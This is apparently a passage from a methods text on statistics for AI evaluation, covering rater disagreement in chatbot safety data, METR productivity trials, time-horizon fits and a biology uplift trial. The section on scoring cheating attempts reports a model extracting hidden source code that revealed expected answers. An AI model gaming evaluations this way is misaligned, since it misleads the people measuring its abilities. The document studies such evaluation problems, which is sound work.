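The corrections for a judge's false alarms and misses treat a human label as the truth, but people disagree about whether a chatbot's reply is safe. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected enough ratings per conversation to study that disagreement. They asked raters about the chatbot's last reply in conversations where people had tried to provoke it into an unsafe answer.

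| | DICES-990 | DICES-350 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 990 | 350 |
| Raters recruited | 173 (US and India) | 123 (US) |
| Ratings per conversation | 60–70 | 123 |
| Safety questions per conversation | 24 | 16 |
| Every rater rates every conversation | no | yes |

After Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 raters from DICES-350 for careless work, 104 raters and 36,400 overall ratings remained. A rating counts as unsafe if the rater answered "yes" to any of the questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics or policy violations, and as unsure if there was no "yes" but at least one "unsure". About 60% of the ratings were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

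### What full crossing separates

All the raters in DICES-350 saw the same conversations, so a rater who flags 50% of them as unsafe is stricter than one who flags 20%. Conversations can also be compared with each other, because the same raters judged all of them. Suppose the overall rate is 33%, and a rater who flags 50% of conversations reads one that 20% of raters flag. The rater is 17 points above average and the conversation is 13 points below, so adding both deviations to 33% predicts a 37% chance of a flag. Any difference between this prediction and the rater's actual judgment is specific to that rater and conversation.

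With one rating per rater-conversation pair, that remainder mixes the rater's real opinion of the conversation with lapses in attention. Those can be separated only by having the same rater rate the same conversation again. In DICES-990, where each rater saw only a subset of the conversations, the analyst also needs a statistical model to distinguish strict raters from raters who received less safe conversations.

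Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, fitted such a model to both parts together, with 1,340 conversations, 252 raters and 101,286 pairs. It treats safe, unsure and unsafe as ordered categories with cutpoints c₁ and c₂, much like the ordered logistic likelihood but with a bell curve (a *probit* model):

P(rating in category j or lower) = Φ(cⱼ − η)

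η = rater + conversation + race + gender + age + education + phase

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Rater and conversation are random effects, and the rest are fixed. Phase records which of three rounds of data collection a rating came from. A larger version of the model adds interactions between race and each of the other fixed terms. Another version replaces phase with an expert's rating of how harmful the conversation is.

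For the version of the model without fixed terms, Homan and colleagues report exponentiated standard deviations. Taking logarithms gives 0.89 for conversations and 0.85 for raters, with the noise fixed at 1. Conversations therefore account for 32% of the variance on the hidden scale, raters' strictness for 28%, and noise for 40%.

### Differences between groups of raters

The table shows the group differences estimated in the version without interactions, converted back from the exponentiated values. The last column applies each difference to a conversation that a typical rater in the comparison group would have a 20% chance of calling unsafe.

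| Group (raters) | Compared with | Difference (probit units) | 95% interval | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Asian (46) | white (48) | +1.12 | 0.78 to 1.48 | 61% (47–74) |
| Indigenous (10) | white | +0.82 | 0.21 to 1.44 | 49% (26–73) |
| Latine (36) | white | +0.25 | −0.12 to 0.62 | 28% (17–41) |
| Black (30) | white | +0.13 | −0.24 to 0.53 | 24% (14–38) |
| East Asian (24) | white | −0.64 | −1.01 to −0.27 | 7% (3–13) |
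| Women (134) | men (117) | +0.22 | −0.02 to 0.46 | 27% (19–35) |

Older raters also called fewer conversations unsafe than younger ones. The largest difference is for South Asian raters. Some of it may be a difference between India and the United States, because more than half of the DICES-990 raters were in India and the equation has no term for country.

These intervals are wide despite the 100,000 ratings because their width depends mainly on the number of raters, so adding conversations would hardly narrow them. Within a group, raters' strictness has a standard deviation of about 0.90. The standard error of the difference between 10 Indigenous and 48 white raters is therefore 0.90 × √(1/10 + 1/48), or 0.31. Multiplying this by 1.96 gives the half-width in the table, 0.61. Using the same formula for the standard error, two groups of 25 raters have a minimum detectable effect of 0.71,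 equivalent to a rise from a 20% chance to 45%. Detecting a rise from 20% to 25% would take about 450 raters in each group.

Homan and colleagues conclude that race has no clear effect on its own and matters mainly in combination with other traits. This conclusion comes from the version of the model with interactions, where the coefficient for race describes only the reference combination (for example, men with a college degree), not an average over everyone in the group. The intervals for three of the five racial differences in the table exclude zero.

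The evidence for effects of demographic combinations is weaker than the paper suggests. The interaction for East Asian women is −0.77, with an interval from −1.46 to −0.08. For South Asian women it is +0.45, but the interval runs from −0.14 to 1.04. The paper calls the effect of low education among Indigenous raters "staggering", although its interval runs from −0.23 to 2.75. The full-data version has 35 coefficients for interactions between race and gender, age or education. Only the coefficient for East Asian women has an interval that excludes zero, and chance alone could produce one or two such results. Partial pooling does not protect against these false positives here because, as with the GAIA effects, each demographic coefficient has a separate prior.

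The interval for South Asian raters in the second phase is −3.3 to 3.2, and several other combinations have nearly the same interval. These intervals probably reflect the prior alone, with no information from the data.

Indigenous raters also seemed to react more strongly to expert-rated harm. Their estimated chance of calling a conversation unsafe rose 33 points, from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones, compared with 11 points for white raters. When Homan and colleagues gave each rater their own slope for harm, the interval for this interaction became about a quarter wider but still narrowly excluded zero. Barr and colleagues would expect this widening from adding a random slope.

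The predictive scores of the models with and without the demographic terms and phase may not be comparable. Each score is a sum over ratings, and 44 raters did not report their race. If the software dropped their ratings when the demographic terms were added, as it does by default, the score rose from −56,412 to −47,374 because the sum had fewer terms. Adding the interactions, which presumably left the set of ratings unchanged, improved the score by only 25.

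### What a majority vote discards

In one DICES-350 conversation, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully encourages the idea. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and 8 were unsure. A majority vote gives the label "unsafe", the same label as if all 104 had agreed. In about a third of five-rater panels drawn from the same population, fewer than three raters would call it unsafe.

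The vote also depends on who is on the panel. Among white raters, 36% called the conversation unsafe, compared with 70% of Black raters. A panel of these two groups would vote "unsafe" if it were half Black and "not unsafe" if it were one fifth Black. An evaluator who keeps the individual ratings can report both percentages or weight them to match the people who will use the system.

Majority voting can also hide a change in a system. If an update raises the share of raters who object to a typical reply from 25% to 40%, the majority still rates the reply safe.

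One striking conversation is weak evidence, however. The gap of 34 points has a standard error of about 14, and among 350 conversations a handful would show a gap this large by chance. The statistical model cannot test whether the gap between Black and white raters varies by conversation, because it shifts all of a group's ratings by the same amount within a phase or level of harm. That test would need a random slope for race that varies by conversation, which Homan and colleagues describe but leave out of the main versions of their model. The small average difference between Black and white raters is compatible with large differences on particular topics.

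Some disagreement is rater error. Aroyo and colleagues looked for raters who finished suspiciously fast (the median was 120 seconds per conversation) or gave every conversation the same label. Accidental clicks also add up, because a single "yes" to any question labels the conversation unsafe. If a rater mistakenly clicks "yes" on 2% of questions, independently, a safe conversation will be labeled unsafe 28% of the time with 16 questions and 38% of the time with 24.

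Homan and colleagues also flagged raters who disagreed with the others unusually often, then inspected their answers by hand before removing anyone. That criterion is risky when the goal is to study disagreement, because a careful rater with a minority view looks much like a careless one. A better test is whether raters give the same answer when they see a conversation again, since sincere judgements should mostly persist and careless answers should change.

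Whether a disagreement reflects a rater's error also depends on the type of question. A rater can be wrong about whether a reply endorses a brand in breach of a written policy, but there may be no wrong answer about whether a joke is hateful. In DICES-350, the expert label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of conversations, and in most of these (30% of all conversations) the expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe. The experts define the rating guidelines, so they may have noticed violations that the crowd missed, or they may have a lower threshold for calling a conversation unsafe. Aroyo and colleagues say they cannot yet fully separate sincere differences from noise. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) extends the approach to AI-generated images, with many raters on each of 1,000 prompts, and also finds that demographics are a useful proxy for differing views.

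### More conversations or more raters

Most evaluations don't have the budget for 104 ratings per conversation. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) asked how to balance the number of items, N, against the number of ratings per item, K, when the total number of ratings is fixed. They fitted distributions of answers to DICES-350 and four other datasets, and simulated two systems. System A's answers follow the same distribution as the human ones, and system B's are mixed with 10% to 40% noise. They varied the total from 100 to 50,000 ratings and K from 1 to 500.

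For every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough to tell the systems apart on at least one metric. The smallest sufficient set of ratings almost always had more than ten per item, compared with the usual three to five. With more than ten ratings per item, 1,000 ratings cover fewer than 100 items.

The best split between items and ratings per item depends on the metric. Suppose 33% of people call each reply unsafe. One system gives "unsafe" verdicts at the same rate, while another always says "safe". With a single human rating per item, the first system disagrees with the human 44% of the time (2 × 0.33 × 0.67) and the second only 33% of the time, so the system that ignores the minority looks better. With many ratings per item, a comparison of distributions shows that the first system matches the humans and the second is off by 33 percentage points. But if the metric compares only the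 majority of a system's verdicts with the majority of the human ratings, both systems approach a perfect score as ratings and verdicts per item increase, so the metric no longer distinguishes them.

When the goal is just an average unsafe rate, extra ratings per item are less useful, and the number of *different* raters matters most. Pandita and colleagues draw each rating independently given the item, so their simulation has no consistently strict or lenient people. In percentage terms, the variance shares above correspond to standard deviations of about 19 points between conversations, 18 between raters and 36 for the remainder. For 1,000 ratings, dividing each variance as in a decision study gives:

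| Conversations | Ratings per conversation | Different raters | Standard error (points) | Minimum detectable effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 100 | 2.2 | 9 |
| 100 | 10 | 100 | 2.9 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 5.9 | 23 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 6.2 | 24 |

The last column is for comparing two versions of a system, each with its own conversations and raters. A comparison can detect much smaller differences if the same people rate both versions. Ten people who each rate 100 conversations give a far less precise average than 100 people who each rate ten. Homan and colleagues likewise recommend that evaluators on a small budget give each rater fewer conversations and recruit more raters per conversation.

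The 1,000-rating result should not be applied to small effects. Mixing 10% or more noise into a system's answers is a larger change than many updates produce. Detecting a difference of two points would require many more ratings under any of these splits.

### A bias that all raters share

Adding raters does not reduce an error that pushes them all in the same direction. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced such an error in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*. Each of their 162 participants read a page about one of six GPT or Claude systems, then used that system for three tasks. The page described the system accurately for 54 participants, as a better system for another 54, and as a worse one for the remaining 54.

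People who had read an inflated description of the system rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 before using it, and those who had read a deflated one rated it at 4.79. After the three tasks, the gap was smaller but remained. How much people changed their ratings was related to whether the system had met their expectations (standardised coefficients of 0.47 and 0.50 on two rating scales), but not to the quality of the work they produced (−0.01 and 0.11).

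The lack of a correlation with quality is less certain than the effect of the description. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores correlated with human scores at only about 0.30, about the same as two humans' scores with each other. Noise of that size weakens any measured correlation with quality. Morabito and colleagues also report that the description did not affect quality (coefficient 0.14, p = 0.28). But the implied 95% interval runs from about −0.11 to 0.39, which includes effects nearly as large as the 0.44 coefficient for the system's actual capability, so an equivalence test with reasonably narrow bounds would fail.

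Suppose a better reputation adds 0.2 points to a system's average rating, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1. With 100 raters per system, the false difference is 1.4 standard errors from zero. With 1,000 raters, it is 4.5 standard errors from zero, and the evaluator will confidently report a difference caused by reputation. Adding a term for each rater to the model cannot correct this, because the bias is part of the system's average.

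Morabito and colleagues recommend hiding the system's identity or measuring each rater's expectations and including them in the analysis. Hiding the name works only if raters can't recognise the system from its style. Another remedy is to cross the real system with the described one, as their study did, and to assign the descriptions at random. The evaluator can then estimate separate effects for the system and its description.

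## Completion times: METR's trial of AI help for software developers

A system's reputation can influence how people rate it, and people can misjudge how much time it saves them. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) therefore timed programmers' work in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They ran the trial at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen programmers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects, and for each task a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI.

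Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. Before the random assignment, the developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%.

The tasks were bug fixes and new features that took two hours on average. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and METR paid them $150 an hour. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. The result therefore describes experts working on familiar code with the tools of early 2025.

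### From log time to a percentage

Completion times are skewed because they cannot fall below zero, while a single bug can double or triple the time a task takes. Developers forecast how long each task would take without AI. For the tasks on which they were later allowed to use AI, these forecasts had a mean of 116 minutes and a standard deviation of 80. A normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation would put 7% of tasks below zero minutes.

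Becker and colleagues therefore fitted a regression to the logarithm of time:

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast) + noise

The variable AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and the forecast is the developer's own estimate of the time without AI. Adding β to the logarithm of the time multiplies the time by e^β. The estimated β is about 0.174, and e^0.174 is about 1.19, so a 30-minute task takes about 6 minutes longer and a two-hour task about 23 minutes longer. A regression on minutes rather than their logarithm would add the same number of minutes to both tasks.

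Adjusting for the forecast helps account for differences in task difficulty, as shared items do in a benchmark. Paired differences aren't available here because only one developer did each task, and only once. Forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with actual times. If their logarithms are equally correlated, the adjustment removes 36% of the variance, which improves precision as much as adding 56% more tasks. It also corrects for chance imbalances in the random assignment. The plain averages differ by 34%, partly because the tasks assigned to AI had longer forecasts (116 minutes against 106).

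β can be converted to a change in average time only if the noise has the same spread in both conditions. The mean of a lognormal distribution is e^(μ + σ²/2), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of log time. If σ were 0.6 without AI and 0.7 with it, a 19% increase in the median would correspond to a 27% increase in the mean. The mean matters more than the median to someone who pays for the total hours.

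The estimand is also the effect of *permission* to use AI. In a sample of screen recordings, developers did not prompt an AI in 16% of the tasks where they could, and they used one in 3 of 54 tasks where they could not. If permission affects completion time only by changing whether developers use AI, the effect of use is 0.174/0.78 in log time, or about 25% more time. That is an upper estimate, since many developers who did not prompt an AI still used AI autocomplete.

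### What the trial could detect

The interval's limits, 1.02 and 1.39, have logarithms of 0.020 and 0.329. Dividing their difference by 3.92 (twice 1.96) gives a standard error of 0.079. The minimum detectable effect is 2.8 times that, or 0.22 in log time, which is a 25% increase or a 20% reduction in completion time.

The observed effect is smaller than this but still significant, at 2.2 standard errors. If the true slowdown were 19%, a repeat of the trial would reach significance only about 60% of the time. With this design, an estimated slowdown must be at least 17% to be significant, so if the true slowdown were 5%, any significant estimated slowdown would be more than three times the true value. Detecting a 5% change with 80% probability would take about 5,000 tasks.

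This standard error treats the 16 developers as fixed. Generalizing to other developers also requires a random slope, because AI may help some and hinder others. If the effect of AI varied between developers with a standard deviation of 0.2 in log time (an invented figure), the standard error would rise to about 0.09 and the interval would just include zero. Becker and colleagues found that standard errors clustered by developer gave intervals similar to their own, while a bootstrap that resampled developers as well as tasks gave somewhat wider ones. Neither method can measure the slope variance precisely with 16 developers.

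Comparisons within the trial provide even weaker evidence. At first, the only developer with more than 50 hours' experience of Cursor seemed to be about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer reported over 100 hours' experience, and adding that person's tasks moved the estimate to roughly zero. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and warn that the trial is too small for so many comparisons.

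### The 2026 follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. METR (2026) published these estimates in February:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval | Standard error (log time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.08 |
| Returning (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% | 0.14 |
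| New (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% | 0.06 |

The second trial did not establish a speed-up, because both of its intervals include zero. The evidence for a change between trials is stronger. The returning developers' estimate is 0.37 lower in log time than the first trial's, and that difference is 2.3 standard errors from zero if the two estimates are independent.

METR nevertheless regards the new data as very weak evidence about the size of the change. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier.

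A small amount of this selection can hide a large effect. Suppose developers hold back one task in five, and AI would have halved the time on those tasks. If AI saves 4% of the time on the tasks they submit, it would save about 13% over all their tasks, assuming that both kinds of task take equally long without AI. Adding developers would narrow the interval, but it would still be centered near 4%.

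The first trial had this problem too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. Random assignment makes the two conditions comparable for the submitted tasks, but it doesn't make those tasks representative of all the developer's work.

Completion time had also become harder to measure, because some developers worked on something else while an AI agent ran and could not say how much time each task had taken. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks that everyone must do, and randomizing AI access by developer instead of by task. Randomizing by developer would stop people from choosing tasks with the random assignment in mind, but it has lower power. With 800 tasks as noisy as those in the first trial, randomizing by task could detect an increase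 of about 13%. If developers' own speeds differ by 0.2 in log time, randomizing 57 developers could detect only an increase of about 21%.

METR also plans to use questionnaires. In a May post about a survey of AI users, METR (2026) warns that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. Participants in the first trial, for example, were wrong about the direction of the effect.

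### Four likelihoods for times

The METR regression in effect uses a lognormal likelihood. Psychologists, who often time decisions lasting about a second, have several others:

| Likelihood | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Lognormal | μ and σ, the mean and standard deviation of log time; e^μ is the median time |
| Shifted lognormal | μ and σ, plus a minimum time that nobody can beat |
| Ex-Gaussian | μ and σ of a bell curve, plus τ, the average length of an added exponential delay |
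| Diffusion | drift (how fast evidence builds up), boundary (how much evidence a person requires), starting point (initial bias) and non-decision time |

The choice between a plain and a shifted lognormal affects what a percentage reduction means. Suppose every programming task needs ten minutes of setup, and AI cuts the remaining time by 30%. A 20-minute task becomes 15% shorter and a two-hour task 27.5% shorter. A shifted lognormal can represent this with one effect and one minimum time, whereas a plain lognormal would need a separate effect for short tasks.

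The choice of distribution may also make little difference. *A note on the normality assumption for Bayesian models of constraint* (2021) reanalysed timed decisions with hierarchical models, in which each person has their own effect. In one dataset, the common effect was a 9% increase in time, or about 57 milliseconds. In the number-comparison data, a shifted lognormal distribution led to much the same conclusions as a normal distribution.

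The mean of an ex-Gaussian is μ + τ, and the analyst can let a treatment change either parameter. If AI doesn't change how long most tasks take but occasionally leads a developer to spend a long time on an approach that fails, τ rises and μ does not change. The effects are in minutes, not percentages, so this likelihood suits tasks of similar length. It can also predict negative times when μ is small compared with σ.

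The diffusion likelihood covers the choice and the time together. It assumes that noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches one of two boundaries, one for each answer. With drift v, boundary separation a, a starting point halfway between the boundaries and noise of standard size, the formulas are:

probability of a correct answer = 1/(1 + e^(−va))

mean decision time = (a/2v) × tanh(va/2)

With v = 1 and a = 2, a person is right 88% of the time and takes 0.76 seconds. Lowering a to 1.5 cuts the time to 0.48 seconds and accuracy to 82%. Raising v to 2.03 instead gives the same 0.48 seconds with 98% accuracy. The times alone cannot distinguish a careless person from a more able one, but times and answers together can. The model is useful for raters who make quick yes-or-no judgements, but it does not describe two hours of programming, which involves many decisions.

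All four can include the random effects from the general equation in the first section. *Bayesian Item Response Modeling in R with brms and Stan* (2019) fits ex-Gaussian and diffusion versions, with effects for both person and item, to data from a test in which people judge rotated figures.

A posterior predictive check on pass-or-fail data can count the items that a system always passes. For completion times, the fastest and slowest values are more informative than the average. With a mean of 116 minutes and a standard deviation of 80, a lognormal distribution produces about four tasks longer than six hours in a set of 246, while a normal distribution produces fewer than one, along with 18 negative times. Too many simulated times below the fastest real one suggests that the model needs a shift. For the diffusion likelihood, the check should compare the times for correct answers with those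 for errors, because the simple version above predicts the same distribution for both.

### Unfinished tasks

A task that someone abandons after two hours has no completion time, but its time is known to exceed two hours. Statisticians call such an observation *right-censored*. For a finished task, the likelihood uses the probability density at the observed time. For one unfinished at time c, it uses the probability of taking longer than c, which for a lognormal is:

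P(time > c) = 1 − Φ((log c − μ)/σ)

Suppose the median time is 60 minutes without AI and 71 with it, σ is 0.62 (about the value that the METR interval implies), and everyone must stop at two hours. About 13% of tasks are then unfinished without AI and 20% with it. In a large sample, the true slowdown of 19% would appear as follows:

| Treatment of unfinished tasks | Estimated slowdown |
|---|---|
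| Leave them out | 11% |
| Record two hours as the completion time | 16% |
| Treat them as censored at two hours | 19% |

Treating unfinished tasks as censored works well when a time limit stops the work, because the reason for stopping carries no extra information about the time remaining. It works less well when people give up, because someone who gives up on a hopeless task probably had much longer to go than others who had already spent the same time. In the METR trial, developers dropped 24 tasks, 11 of them because they proved too hard, and failed to finish another 13. If some tasks are impossible for the person, the analyst needs a separate equation for whether they ever finish.

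Becker and colleagues left these tasks out, after checking that developers had not dropped them because of the AI condition. For developers who finished everything they had committed to, the slowdown was 21%. Another 27 tasks had no final completion time because nobody had reviewed the code by the end of the study, so the researchers filled in the average time spent after review in the same condition. When they instead filled in an hour for one condition and zero for the other, the slowdown was 14% or 23%, depending on which condition got the hour.

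### What a system's response time measures

An evaluator could time an AI system as they would a person, by measuring its latency, the delay before an answer arrives. Latency is roughly the wait for a free machine, plus the number of tokens (short pieces of text) the system generates times the time per token, plus the time any tools take. Only the number of tokens and the use of tools depend much on how the system approaches the problem. The rest depends on hardware and on how many other people are using the system.

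*Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* compared four model families on questions about eye health. GPT 5.2's median response time was around five seconds. With one prompt, the smallest family, OSS-20b, had a maximum length of 22,309 tokens and a maximum response time of 462 seconds. If both figures come from the same answer, the model generated 48 tokens a second, and a provider running it at 200 would have returned the same text in under two minutes. Because completion time depends on the provider's speed, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives no exact times for AI agents, though it notes that they are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

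Latency is still the right outcome to measure if the claim is about how long users wait. An evaluator can alternate the systems through the day so that busy periods affect both. The evaluator can also add a random effect for each session to the model.

Token counts measure an AI system's effort more closely than processing time does. A team at MIT compared the number of reasoning tokens that systems generate before answering with the time people took on the same problems. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, the team used tokens because processing time depends more on hardware than on effort. The preprint, *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, covered four kinds of reasoning, and the published 2025 version covered seven. For DeepSeek-R1, Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, give the published version's average correlation between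 token counts and human times as 0.57 across problems of the same kind and 0.97 across kinds.

A correlation of 0.57 means that token counts account for about a third of the variance in human times among problems of the same kind. The correlation of 0.97 is based on seven averages, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.996. Question length may explain part of the correlation between tokens and time, since longer questions take people longer to read. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), question length had a correlation of 0.67 with human time. For GPT-OSS-120B, token counts still correlated with human time after the analysis controlled for question length.

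*Pseudowords as probes* (2026) used 50 invented words and found no general correspondence between human times and the token counts of reasoning systems, although o4-mini showed a positive correlation. With 50 items, a study can reliably detect only correlations above about 0.39, so this one could have missed weaker ones.

Even where token counts correlate with human times, the two can behave differently on a single problem. Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, found that systems spend more tokens on a problem when they get it wrong than when they get it right, while people spend less time when they get it wrong. Keeping only correct answers would therefore tend to remove a system's longest attempts and a person's shortest ones. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), which compares people and AI on content moderation, points out that different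 mechanisms can produce the same correlation if each adapts to the structure of the task.

Hu and Wang tested whether the match depends on the reasoning-effort setting. They found nearly identical average correlations at low, medium and high effort for two GPT-OSS systems, and concluded that training fixes how a system distributes its effort. But the setting hardly changed the number of tokens used on arithmetic, and changed it only modestly elsewhere. By the paper's own standard, an unchanged correlation is uninformative when the manipulation fails. The Bayes factors of 0.41 to 0.43, which compare the evidence for an effect with the evidence for none, were also inconclusive.

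Token counts, like human times, need care with limits. If a system reaches its token limit without answering, its count is right-censored at the limit. Some counts are also rounded. *Think Fast* (2026) reports that o3-mini's reasoning tokens come in multiples of 64, which matters little for a count of 10,000 but a lot for one of 128. An analyst can treat a rounded count as *interval-censored*, using the probability that the true count lies between two bounds.

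### Human time as a measure of difficulty

METR also uses human completion times for a different purpose, to measure how hard tasks are for AI agents. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the *time horizon*, the length of task, in human time, at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. It is not the time for which an agent can work alone. For each system separately, METR fits a logistic curve:

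P(success) = 1/(1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. When t equals h, the exponent is zero, so the probability is one half. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, horizons of about 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80% imply a slope of about 0.6.

METR's model is close to the logistic model that NIST used, but NIST estimated each question's difficulty from the systems' results, while METR bases it on how long the task takes people and has no random effect for whatever else makes a task hard. Tasks of similar length still differ in difficulty. Among those that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR accounts for some of this variation with a bootstrap that resamples families of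 similar tasks, then tasks, then attempts.

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in the fit. The software had been applying a penalty proportional to the squared slope (β²), which made every curve too flat. Removing it lowered recent systems' 50% horizons by up to 20% and generally raised their 80% horizons. METR's accompanying analysis (2026) shows that the slope is sensitive to results on easy tasks. With a 12-hour horizon, the curve gives a 0.14% chance of failing a one-minute task if the slope is 1, and about 2% if it is 0.6. A few careless failures on short tasks therefore flatten the whole curve. When METR changed Opus 4.6's record to a perfect one on tasks under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better.

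Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. The version that best predicted results on held-out families gave all systems the same slope, which is the limiting case of partial pooling.

The human times are noisy too. METR takes the geometric mean of successful attempts, which suits lognormal times. It estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. METR leaves out the times of failed attempts, much like the unfinished tasks above, so some hard tasks may look shorter than they are. If no attempt succeeds, a researcher estimates the length. In January, METR (2026) had measured times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

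Because of noise, the longest recorded lengths are probably overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest systems. To estimate the effect, METR added more noise to the lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 36%, but METR considers the method very uncertain.

METR's confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction. This corresponds to a standard error in log time of about 0.35 for each system, and 0.5 for a comparison of two systems if their errors are independent. The minimum detectable difference is then a factor of four. In another post from January, METR (2026) estimates that horizons recently grew about sixfold in nine months, so a factor of four is about seven months of progress. Resampling the same tasks for both systems would make the comparison more precise, as pairing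 does on a benchmark, but METR bootstraps each system separately.

### How to score an attempt that cheats

In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public system it had tested with the same agent setup. In one task, for example, the system extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon depended mostly on how METR scored such attempts:

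| Scoring of cheating attempts | 50% horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Left out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Success | over 270 | – |

METR does not regard any of these as a robust measurement, and considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

The three rules estimate different quantities. Counting cheating as failure estimates how often the system completes a task honestly in this setup, which depends partly on whether it tries to. Counting cheating as success estimates how often the system gets a passing score, honestly or not. Excluding the cheating attempts comes closest to estimating what the system could do without cheating, but only if its honest attempts at a task show how the others would have gone had it not cheated. For several of the long tasks that matter most, no honest attempts remained,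 which explains the upper limit of 11,400 hours.

The flat slope of the curve magnifies the disagreement. Suppose a system makes ten attempts at a task, with three honest successes, four honest failures and three cheats. Its success rate is 30% if cheats count as failures, 43% if they are excluded and 60% if they count as successes. Going from 30% to 60% is a change of 1.25 logits. With a slope of 0.6, a change of that size at every task length multiplies the time horizon by e^(1.25/0.6), or about eight.

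## A laboratory trial of whether AI helps novices in biology

METR's trial timed experts at work they already knew how to do. Biosecurity researchers worry that AI could let untrained people do laboratory work that would otherwise be beyond them, a gain they call *uplift*. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026), but it was unclear whether such answers would help a beginner in a laboratory.

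*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial run by Active Site, a research non-profit. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked alone through 39 four-hour sessions. Active Site assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

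Participants got goals and equipment but no instructions. After a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid, they could attempt four tasks: cell culture, DNA assembly, the production of a harmless virus, and RNA measurement. The first three of these form the "core sequence", a stand-in for making a virus from its genetic code. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

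### Four successes against five

The primary outcome was completing the whole core sequence. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62). In its post *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site remarks that one or two lucky participants could swing this result. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised the ratio to 1.18.

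| Outcome | Internet (%) | AI (%) | Ratio (95% interval) | Detectable AI rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence | 6.6 | 5.2 | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | 22 |
| Warm-up | 78 | 82 | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) | 93 |
| Cell culture | 55 | 69 | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) | 76 |
| DNA assembly | 18 | 16 | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) | 38 |
| Virus production | 12 | 18 | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) | 30 |
| RNA measurement | 7 | 10 | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) | 22 |

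The last column is the internet group's rate plus the minimum detectable effect for a trial of this size.

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences is significant. Cell culture comes closest to significance, with p = 0.059. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates for cell culture were 80% with AI and 62.5% without, with p = 0.025. Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing four tasks, because they regard each as a separate skill. Holm's method would require the smallest of the four p-values to be below 0.0125. Their tests are also one-sided, which halves the p-value when the AI group is ahead and means that the tests cannot detect harm from AI.

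### What the primary test could have found

If the true rates were 6.6% and 22%, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.066 × 0.934/76 + 0.22 × 0.78/76), or 5.5 percentage points. Multiplying by 2.8 gives a minimum detectable effect of about 15 points, the gap between the two rates. AI would therefore have had to make success more than three times as likely for the trial to detect the effect reliably.

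Hong and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probability that chance alone would split the successes at least this unevenly. A one-sided test has a lower threshold for significance than a two-sided test, but Fisher's test is conservative with small counts, and the two effects roughly cancel. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group needed 13 for a significant result.

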